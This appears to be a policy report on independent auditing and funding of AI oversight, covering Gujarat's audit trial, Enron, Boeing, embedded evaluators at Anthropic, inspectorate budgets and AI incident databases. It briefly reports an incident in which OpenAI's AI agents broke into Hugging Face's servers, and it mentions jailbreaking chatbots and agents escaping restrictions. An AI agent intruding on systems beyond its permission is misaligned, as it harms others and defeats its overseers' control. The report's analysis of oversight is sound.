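The researchers and the regulator tried a different arrangement for two years. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants, and randomly assigned about half to the new scheme. The researchers drew an auditor by lot for each factory in the scheme and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. The other factories reported paying their auditors about $480 on average. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits, typically about ten days later, to repeat a random fifth of the readings taken by auditors in the scheme. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned about $1,050 per audit, and the worst quarter earned $700.

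The colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system, whose auditors didn't expect to be checked. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, but the repeat readings put 59% of them above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just under the limit (at least three-quarters of it), compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings.

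Under the new scheme, false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the factories in the new scheme, so the improvement did not come from attracting better auditors. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the factories.

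The researchers made all the changes at once, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from the random draw, the fee, the repeat visits or the bonus. They have some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that the bonus helped by itself. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. A random draw does little if the fee doesn't cover the measurements, and repeat visits are a weak deterrent if factories can keep hiring lenient auditors. The study's funders provided the money for the pool, so the study doesn't show whether factories would have accepted a levy.

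The trial's lessons apply only partly to AI. A second team can measure pollution from the same chimney ten days later, but much of an AI audit is a judgement about an argument, and two honest teams may disagree. A second team could still rerun a sample of the dangerous-capability tests, or recount the break-in attempts a monitor missed. Random rechecks would therefore keep auditors honest about facts but leave them more freedom in their conclusions. Gujarat's regulator also punished factories when it had evidence, and an accurate AI audit may change little if no enforcer acts on it.

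### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five biggest accounting firms, approved the accounts of the Texas energy trader Enron until shortly before Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had used partnerships run by its finance chief to hide debts and inflate profits. In 2000 it paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron, a risky client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. When Carl Bass, an in-house expert on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the Enron account.

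Enron's fees made up less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so the firm could have afforded to lose them. But Enron was the Houston office's biggest client, and the partner who approved its accounts had built a career on it. Even a firm with thousands of clients can leave the decision to approve a company's accounts to a partner whose career depends on that company.

After the collapse, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. The board visits the biggest audit firms every year and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. The Act also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, and made the lead partner hand over after five years. As Duflo and colleagues note,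 three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted companies to have to change audit firms as well, but Congress didn't agree, and companies still pay their own auditors.

Inspections seem to have helped. Some foreign governments refused to let the board inspect auditors on their territory, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare inspected and uninspected auditors. His 2016 study found that auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. But in 2024 the board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 39% of the audits it reviewed. It picks many of those audits because they look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower.

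### Boeing's engineers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't employ enough specialists to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's engineers approve work on the FAA's behalf. It used to appoint these engineers one by one. Under a system it adopted in 2005, Boeing selected and managed the engineers, while the FAA supervised the programme.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. It contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once needed more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA knew this, but none told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the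 engineers in this role who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

These engineers had no contract to renew, but they depended on the company for their salary, answered to a manager and worked with colleagues who had a deadline. FAA officials didn't know enough to ask about changes that nobody had reported to them. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to resume approving each engineer and by penalising managers who interfere with them. An AI law that let a developer's own safety team certify its models for the government would have the same problems, probably sooner, because the team would know so much more than the officials.

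### The first audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. It forbids fees that depend on the result, bars auditors who sold the company related services in the previous year, and requires a change of auditor after ten years.

Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024, and large accounting and consulting firms wrote most of them. The auditors found that several of their clients had failed to meet particular duties, and under the EU's audit rules a single failure makes the overall opinion negative.

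The audits were weaker on the questions that matter most for AI. The Act tells platforms to assess "systemic risks" and reduce them with reasonable and effective measures, but it doesn't define "reasonable" or "effective", so auditors often had to rely on the platform's own definitions. Some auditors also gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, which left out some of the most disputed conduct. No regulator has published repeat tests on a random sample of these audits, so there is no figure like Gujarat's 29% for how many passes were false.

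### Drawing lots, pooling fees and rotating auditors

Anthropic has itself proposed part of the Gujarat remedy. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's 2026 framework for regulation would require developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. It would also have evaluators rated and assigned to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient one.

Anthropic's own arrangements don't work that way yet. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic pays Accenture for this work and says pooled or government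 funding would be better.

Accenture has another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude to help customers adopt it. This resembles the consulting that Andersen sold to Enron, and an accounting firm in Accenture's position would probably have to give up either the auditing or the joint business. Anthropic's candour about the funding is welcome, but a harsh report would still upset Accenture's business partner.

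A pool would be simple to set up. Each developer would pay a levy based on its size, and a public body would draw an auditor at random from a list and pay the fee. The draw is harder, since a team that is good at biological risks may know little about securing model weights. It would have to be limited to teams with the right skills and no conflicts of interest, which might leave only two teams for some jobs. Governments could also let the company keep choosing its auditor and spend a smaller pool on a second team that rechecks a random fifth of the work. This would copy the repeat visits in Gujarat without assigning auditors at random, and the trial can't show how well that would work.

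Rotation has less evidence behind it. Under Gujarat's old rules, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and auditors still falsely passed 29% of readings. If factories favour lenient auditors, forcing them to switch firms only passes the job to another lenient one. Changing the individual auditors may help more. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) studied thousands of audits of factories that supply global brands, and found that auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had been to the factory before. In AI, though, each new team first has to learn how the company works. Replacing only a few members each year would keep some of that knowledge.

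Inspecting the auditors looks more promising, provided they don't know which of their files the inspectors will open. KPMG, another of the big accounting firms, hired staff from the US audit oversight board and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then improved the files for those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. California's AB 1405 makes AI auditors keep their records for ten years, so a future inspector would have records to examine.

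### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a larger change, which they call regulatory markets. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of a certain kind of accident, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy regulation from one of these firms, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would monitor the results and withdraw licences from firms that didn't achieve the outcomes.

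*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. Private bodies, again authorised by government, would certify that a developer meets a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough, and wants several private bodies to try different methods. He wants them to oversee whole companies rather than individual models, because developers now change their models almost weekly and any legal definition of a frontier model soon goes out of date.

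Both plans could attract people who would never work for a government salary, and a private body can rewrite a test in a week. But both let developers choose their regulator. Gujarat also licensed its auditors and could revoke their licences, but competition still drove the price of a report below the cost of measuring anything. Ball says his proposal includes safeguards against this race to the bottom, but it also lets a developer leave the scheme if it finds every private body too strict. How many stay will depend on how much the legal protection is worth to them, and victims of misuse give up more as that protection becomes more valuable.

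Hadfield and Clark would have the government check the regulators' outcomes. That could work for frequent harms. If one regulator's clients suffer 50 data leaks a year and another's suffer five, officials can see which regulator to question. Catastrophes are too rare for this, because a lax regulator and a strict one could both report zero man-made epidemics for ten years, and the government would learn almost nothing about which was which. It would have to inspect the regulators' methods instead, which would require much of the expertise that these plans are meant to draw from the private sector.

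### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed another arrangement in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wants every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation.

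An auditor who works in the company's offices can hear that a test went badly on the day it happens and notice if it is missing from the report a month later, while one who comes once a year reads what staff have prepared. By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

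The drawback is that evaluators may come to like the people they are checking. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that evaluators would get a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays, until the employees were almost their friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Andersen's history supports their concern. Its auditors had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters and joined in the company's social life, and several of their former colleagues worked for Enron.

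Amodei points to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, but that precedent is mixed. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision. In his 2009 report, Beim described examiners who deferred to the banks and hesitated to speak up. Those examiners worked for a public authority and the banks could not remove them, whereas a company can withdraw an invited evaluator's access at any time.

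Gyges (2026), in the newsletter essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and because its people are too close to Anthropic's. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that under the rules for accountants METR would probably have to withdraw.

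That goes too far as a verdict on METR's work so far. METR doesn't depend on fees from Anthropic. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and it has twice published the view that Anthropic's case for low risk was inadequate. But Gyges is right about the structure, because METR does depend on Anthropic for access, and an evaluator can soften a report to keep access just as it can to keep fees. The shared offices and friendships are easier to fix than most conflicts of interest, since METR could move out and keep close friends of Anthropic's staff off the team.

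### Who decides what the evaluators publish?

Amodei promised that evaluators could publish their findings. Anthropic could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety".

Some redaction for security seems unavoidable, but the word "proprietary" could cover almost anything a company knows about its own models. A developer could leave an auditor's conclusion in place and remove the evidence needed to persuade readers of it. In its November report on Anthropic, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep confidential.

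The companies have also bargained hard over these terms. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report in which two people who knew about the talks said that, until at least 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication, weeks after promising evaluators that they could work freely. One of them added that Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, while it reviews and approves reports by new firms as they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that reviewers can say when it has made large cuts.

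Anthropic's exception is hard to defend. A new firm has the least standing to resist a client and is the most likely to want a second contract. A neutral person, such as a retired judge, could instead settle disputes over redactions by reading the passage in confidence and deciding whether it contains a secret. Courts already handle trade secrets in much this way. A law could also let evaluators send the full text to a regulator, even if the company wants to keep parts of it from the public.

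### Can staff talk to an evaluator?

An evaluator also needs employees who feel free to speak. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why, and *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026, Associated Press) gives both accounts.

OpenAI said its investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident, disclosed in July, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.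 Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI systems. According to a letter from the three, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company may fairly dismiss someone who passes on secrets without permission, even to an evaluator, and may have good reasons not to publish the details. But the effect on an audit could be much the same whoever is right. An OpenAI engineer who gets a call from METR now has to wonder which answers could end their career, and the safest reply is to refer METR to the legal department. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement over safety.

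Whistleblower law may not do much to protect employees who talk to a private evaluator. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or someone responsible inside the company, but it does not list private evaluators. An audit contract could close part of this gap by stating in advance what employees may tell the evaluator and requiring the company to notify the evaluator if it disciplines anyone for sharing that information. Lawmakers could go further and protect reports to a registered auditor in the same way as reports to a public authority.

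### A market with a handful of clients

Only a few companies train the most capable models, which probably makes the incentive problem worse. An auditor with 40 clients of equal size loses 2.5% of its revenue if one leaves, while an auditor with four loses 25%. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

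Reuters reported that companies and evaluators have discussed banning reviewers from working at two laboratories at once, to keep secrets from reaching competitors. If the ban applied to whole firms, an evaluator might have only one client, as the Andersen partner in Houston did, which would deepen this dependence. A ban only on individual reviewers would protect the secrets nearly as well, and the firm could still afford to lose a client.

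A shortage of auditors can also protect bad ones. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after it was convicted of obstructing justice, a conviction the Supreme Court later overturned, and its clients moved to the four remaining large firms. Regulators have worried since then about losing another. If only three firms could audit a frontier developer, a government would hesitate to ban one of them, however poor its work.

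But a small market has some advantages. Five developers can agree on a common fund more easily than 5,000 can, and if one of the five drops its auditor, people will notice. American listed companies must already announce a change of auditor within four business days and disclose certain earlier disagreements with the auditor, and the departing auditor must say whether it agrees with the company's account. A similar rule for AI developers would cost almost nothing and make it harder to replace a strict auditor quietly.

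## How much staff and money does oversight take?

Even if developers pay their own auditors, someone in government has to read the reports, recheck some of the work and act on the findings. The public bodies that examine frontier models today spend most of their money on research and testing, and only the EU's can punish a developer.

### Current budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute had a budget of £66 million for 2025/26. DSIT (2025), its parent department, planned to follow this with £60 million a year until 2029/30 to "maintain current operations". In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. If the Treasury spreads that over four years, the institute will have £90 million a year. The institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025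 to 2026. It has no enforcement powers, so none of its budget pays for enforcement.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has much less. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its current budget at $11 million and the administration's request for the 2027 financial year at $28 million. The increase would pay for more testing of cyber, chemical and biological threats and more analysis of Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in January that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). NIST (2026) lists the center's priorities as the adoption of American AI, competition with China and security. Enforcement isn't on the list, so enforcement's share is also zero.

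The EU AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, gave these figures to the European Parliament before the office's new powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The safety unit makes up just under 30% of the office, but the share working on enforcement is probably higher because the lawyers who handle compliance work in another unit.

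In May 2024, the Commission already planned for its AI Office to employ more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. Two years later, the amended AI Act put the office in charge of many AI products as well as models. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, calls the projected staffing inadequate and recommends at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

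Most American states have no separate AI inspectorate. California and Illinois leave their frontier laws to attorneys general, who have to fit AI cases in alongside fraud, pollution and antitrust cases. New York's RAISE Act creates a specialised office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large frontier developers, but the Act doesn't take effect until January 2027. The closest comparison among established state offices is California's privacy agency, which can audit companies and has written rules on automated decisions. In 2020, voters guaranteed it $10 million a year, adjusted for inflation. That money also has to cover writing rules and educating the public, so only part of it is left for enforcement across every industry in the state.

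### What older inspectorates have

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects workplaces, had a budget of about $632 million in 2024 and spent roughly 38% of it on federal enforcement. Much of the rest went to state programmes and advice for employers. Together with the states, it had about 1,850 inspectors for more than eight million workplaces, or one inspector for every 4,000 or more workplaces. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, has long stationed at least two inspectors permanently at each nuclear power plant, because there are few plants and an accident at one could be a disaster.

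AI oversight needs both resident inspectors and visits to a sample of companies. The few frontier developers could each have a resident team, as nuclear plants do, but inspectors can't visit every company that uses AI to screen job applicants or approve loans.

British regulators told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that they lacked the money to do even the sampling well, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, has had the same £17.1 million budget since 2012. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said this amounted to a 35% cut. The commission would therefore need about £26 million to match its 2012 purchasing power, with nothing extra for work on AI.

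Regulators usually ask for more money, but these witnesses asked for few new powers. They said equality law largely covers discrimination by AI, and that a lack of staff leaves them reacting to problems instead of looking for them. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, and the witnesses wanted a body to coordinate these regulators rather than one new regulator for everything. A shared team of engineers would be a sensible start, since the equality commission may need a machine learning specialist for only a few weeks a year.

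### What the money buys

Inspectors spend most of their money on people. Engineers rerun a developer's tests and design new ones. Lawyers write document demands that will survive a challenge in court, and they need to be involved early because a badly drafted demand can delay an inspection by months.

Computing is the next large expense. Testing whether an AI agent breaks out of its restrictions may take thousands of long sessions, and the newest models are expensive to run. Developers sometimes offer free use of their models. Under the Treasury's October plan, a new public biosecurity laboratory gets £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory will detect biological threats, so the credits create no obvious conflict of interest, but an inspectorate would have a serious conflict if two-thirds of its resources came from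 the companies it inspects.

Inspectors also need isolated computers and locked rooms for unreleased models and for test results that could help someone make a weapon. New staff may wait months for security clearance before they can enter those rooms. Long cases require multi-year funding. Company lawyers know that an agency with a one-year budget will hesitate to start a dispute that could take three years.

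Pay is the hardest problem in hiring. The main US federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000, and Britain's institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. Frontier developers can offer experienced researchers several times as much, often partly in shares. Public bodies can still attract people who care about the work or want to see several companies' models. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had recruited researchers from Oxford and Google but at the time had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. The office had also hired someone from the British institute, which helped the office but did not increase the total number of public inspectors.

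### A rough estimate for one country

Suppose a government wants a permanent team at each of five frontier developers, plus yearly checks on 1,000 companies that use AI. Each of the 1,000 companies gets a five-day document review, and engineers also spend 60 working days per company testing the systems of 100 of them. Each employee can spend 200 days a year on cases. The staff costs below include pensions, offices and support. All of these figures are assumptions that readers can easily change.

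| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Teams at frontier developers** | 12 people at each of five companies, at $400,000 each | $24 million |
| **Computing and model access** | $2 million per developer | $10 million |
| **Secure rooms and travel** | $1 million per developer | $5 million |
| **Checks on 1,000 firms** | 11,000 working days, or 55 people at $200,000 each | $11 million |
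| **Equipment and travel for full inspections** | $10,000 for each of 100 firms | $1 million |
| **Court cases** | 20 at $250,000 each | $5 million |
| **Management, training and complaints** | One-fifth of everything above | $11 million |
| **Total** | | **$67 million** |

The total depends mostly on what the specialists cost. If the 60 people at frontier developers cost $800,000 each, which is closer to what industry pays, the bill rises by $29 million to about $96 million. Halving the length of the full inspections saves less than $4 million, so a government won't save much by cutting back on visits to ordinary companies.

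Each frontier team costs $7.8 million, or about $9.4 million including its share of overheads. That is in line with the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues expect for their two highest levels of assurance. The American center's $11 million would pay for one team and little else, and the $28 million in the budget request would pay for about three. Britain's £60 million, roughly $80 million, would cover the whole scheme, but only if the institute gave up its research.

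Checking 1,000 firms gives a reasonably good estimate of how common violations are. If the inspectorate picks the firms at random and finds that 5% have broken a rule, the true rate is probably between about 3.6% and 6.4%. But a five-day review can only find violations that appear in the documents, and the 100 full inspections give a much less precise estimate.

### Taxes, levies, fees or fines

Funding an inspector through taxes keeps it independent of the industry but not of politicians, who can underfund it without repealing any law. Stephenson's frozen budget is an example.

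Regulators can fund oversight with a levy on the companies they oversee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it licenses, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority also charges the firms it supervises. Unlike a fee that a developer pays its own auditor, a levy is compulsory, and the company can't switch to a different regulator. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the $9.4 million in the estimate above is less than 0.1% of sales.

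A levy to fund AI inspections would work better if it were based on revenue or computing power rather than profit. The EU charges very large online platforms for supervision under the Digital Services Act, but caps the fee at 0.05% of worldwide profit, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. Under the same formula, a frontier developer that spent more on computing than it earned would get its inspections free, however dangerous its models were. In 2025 an EU court annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act.

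If an agency charges for each inspection, companies with more problems pay more, but they also have a reason to dispute every hour billed. The agency also has to know whom to charge. New York State's labour department charges for inspecting boilers, but state auditors found that it had no complete record of them, CNY News reported. The department had also failed to collect $3.8 million from boiler owners, asbestos contractors and employers who broke safety rules. An AI inspectorate would have the same trouble identifying companies that use AI, since few places keep a list of them.

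Fines are a poor source of regular income for a regulator. Inspectors who depended on them would have a reason to pursue the cases with the largest fines, and would run short of money in years when companies behaved well. Britain lets its data regulator keep a limited amount of the fines it collects to cover legal costs, which avoids most of the problem.

The best combination seems to be a levy on frontier developers to fund the resident teams, and taxes to fund the rest. Companies that only use AI could pay a small yearly fee, as British organisations that handle personal data do.

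### New York City's hiring law

In 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, which *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer can't use software to choose between job candidates unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias in the past year. Employers must publish information about the audit and tell candidates about the software. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

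The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it puts 40% of men and 30% of women through to the next round, women have an "impact ratio" of 30/40, or 0.75. American employment lawyers treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer who publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with that law, though the employer may have broken other discrimination laws.

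The law also lets employers decide whether it applies to them. It covers software that replaces human judgement, overrides it or counts for more than any other factor. An employer can conclude that it needs no audit if it says its recruiters give the software's score no more weight than a candidate's experience.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Nobody outside the other companies could tell whether they had broken the law, used no such software, decided that theirs fell outside the law, or sent the notice by email. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them, since a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more than the fine for not publishing.

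Enforcement depended on complaints. In testimony on the effects of automation, DCWP said that the subject was "outside the scope of the agency", that it had received few complaints and that it put education first. But complaints are a poor way to find this kind of harm, because rejected applicants rarely learn that software made the choice. Couriers, by contrast, can see when money is missing from a payslip, and they filed 1,007 complaints under the city's delivery worker laws in 2024, according to DCWP's *Worker Protection Data 2024*.

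The New York State Comptroller audited the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law and called the enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

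DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and how employers had published the results. The department had a workbook for such reviews and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but it made little use of either. *Null Compliance* says the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the department had this power and rarely used it.

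The department blamed a lack of resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It had hardly looked for violations, so its failure to see them is weak evidence that they were rare. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but wouldn't study why so few people complained or set up a way to find violations without complaints. More money would have helped with that work, but routing a phone call correctly or opening a workbook costs very little.

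DCWP now has a bigger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, used to run consumer protection at the FTC and has made algorithmic decisions one of his early priorities. The first test is whether the department goes back to the 17 potential violations it had declined to investigate fully.

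### Too few qualified auditors

Private auditors could take on some of this work, but few of them audit frontier AI. If ten developers each needed a moderate audit every year, and each audit took eight people four months, the work would require about 27 full-time auditors. That is a small number, but the teams need people who can test models, assess computer security and weigh evidence as an accountant does. Developers, METR and government institutes all want to hire the same people.

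Auditing hiring software takes more people but less specialized skills, since anyone who knows basic statistics can calculate an impact ratio. The auditors' difficulty is getting information about the software, which most employers lease. *Null Compliance* notes that neither the employer nor its auditor can usually see the vendor's training data or how its system works. Training more auditors won't solve this unless the law also requires vendors to disclose that information.

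Several bodies have started to set professional standards. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for organisations that certify how companies manage AI. Accreditation bodies can use it to check these certifiers. But the certifiers examine a company's procedures, so they could approve a developer without learning whether its model helps people make weapons. ISACA, an association of information technology auditors, has introduced an AI exam for people with an auditing qualification. The British government announced plans in 2025 for a code of ethics, a skills framework and an £11 million fund for new methods of checking AI. California's registry and Virginia's possible licences would identify auditors without training them.

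Trainees can learn the vocabulary and the rules on conflicts of interest by studying for exams, but they can learn to judge whether a developer's safety argument holds up only by practising on real audits. The first laws that require audits will therefore also create most of the training places. Public institutes can help too, because their former staff can become auditors. If each of the British institute's 100 technical staff stayed for an average of three years, about 33 people a year would leave with experience of testing unreleased models. Some would join developers, but the rest could supply more auditors each year than the ten audits above require.

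## Which AI harms are reported most, and which do enforcers pursue?

Nobody can say which AI harms happen most often, though an authority with few investigators would like to know. Three public databases collect reports of AI harm, but almost all the reports come from news stories, so they mainly reflect what journalists noticed. Unintended harm is reported somewhat more often than intentional harm, but intentional harm's share has been growing. Nuisances hardly appear. Enforcers have acted on all three kinds. In the cases below, they moved fastest when the company needed a permit or when a government was willing to block the product outright.

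### How the databases code intent

The AI Incident Database numbers each event, or series of related events, in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new entries from May to July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1,618. Atherton had counted 108 from November to January and, in the spring roundup, 109 from February to April. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and by October 2025 had already passed the 2024 total.

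The OECD's monitor is much larger because software gathers its entries from the news. Its *AIM* page listed about 17,629 "incidents and hazards" in mid-September 2026. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an incident as something that has led to actual harm and a hazard as something that could plausibly do so, so the total includes cases where no harm had happened. Each entry lists the type of harm and who suffered it, but not whether anyone intended it.

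The MIT AI Risk Repository provides the most useful coding of intent. It is a classification of AI risks that a language model has applied to the AI Incident Database, and it defines harm as intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing some goal. The database's *MIT* page shows 560 incidents coded as unintentional (57%), 416 as intentional (42%) and 12 as neither. These 988 incidents don't include the newest ones, and the balance may have shifted. According to MIT's incident tracker, the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share involving fraud and scams.

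An older coding produced very different results. Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, judged 72 of 100 early incidents to be accidents, 24 unclear and only four "deliberate or expected", according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page. Much of the change probably comes from cheap image, voice and video generators, which are now involved in about half of reported incidents. Some of it comes from the definitions. CSET asked whether the people responsible for the system expected it to behave as it did, and a scammer using another company's voice generator may not count as one of those people.

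### Six ways AI causes harm

Enforcers can't decide whom to pursue from intent alone. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a later CSET study, sorts incidents by how the harm came about.

| Mechanism | Did anyone intend harm? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm by design** | Yes, the developer | An app makes fake nude pictures of real women |
| **Misuse** | Yes, the user | Forum users clone celebrities' voices to read out hateful messages |
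| **Attack on an AI system** | Yes, the attacker | Users trick a chatbot into explaining how to commit crimes |
| **AI failure** | No | Software in Arkansas miscalculates home-care hours for over 19% of the disabled people in a programme |
| **Failure of human oversight** | No | Reviewers at an English-testing company accept software's accusations of cheating, and Britain cancels thousands of visas |
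| **Integration harm** | No | Chicago's gunshot detectors send out so many patrols that police answer emergency calls more slowly |

In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures, more than to any other mechanism. Most incidents were unintentional. In another 48, someone clearly intended harm, but Hoffmann couldn't tell whether the developer had built the system for that purpose or a user had misused an ordinary one. An enforcer would have to determine which before choosing a defendant.

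The totals also make the line between intentional and unintentional harm look firmer than it is. Hoffmann describes intent as a spectrum, with carelessness and reckless disregard of obvious dangers in the middle, and counts borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. Courts often punish recklessness much more heavily than honest mistakes, so some of the "unintentional" cases could be among the most serious an enforcer handles.

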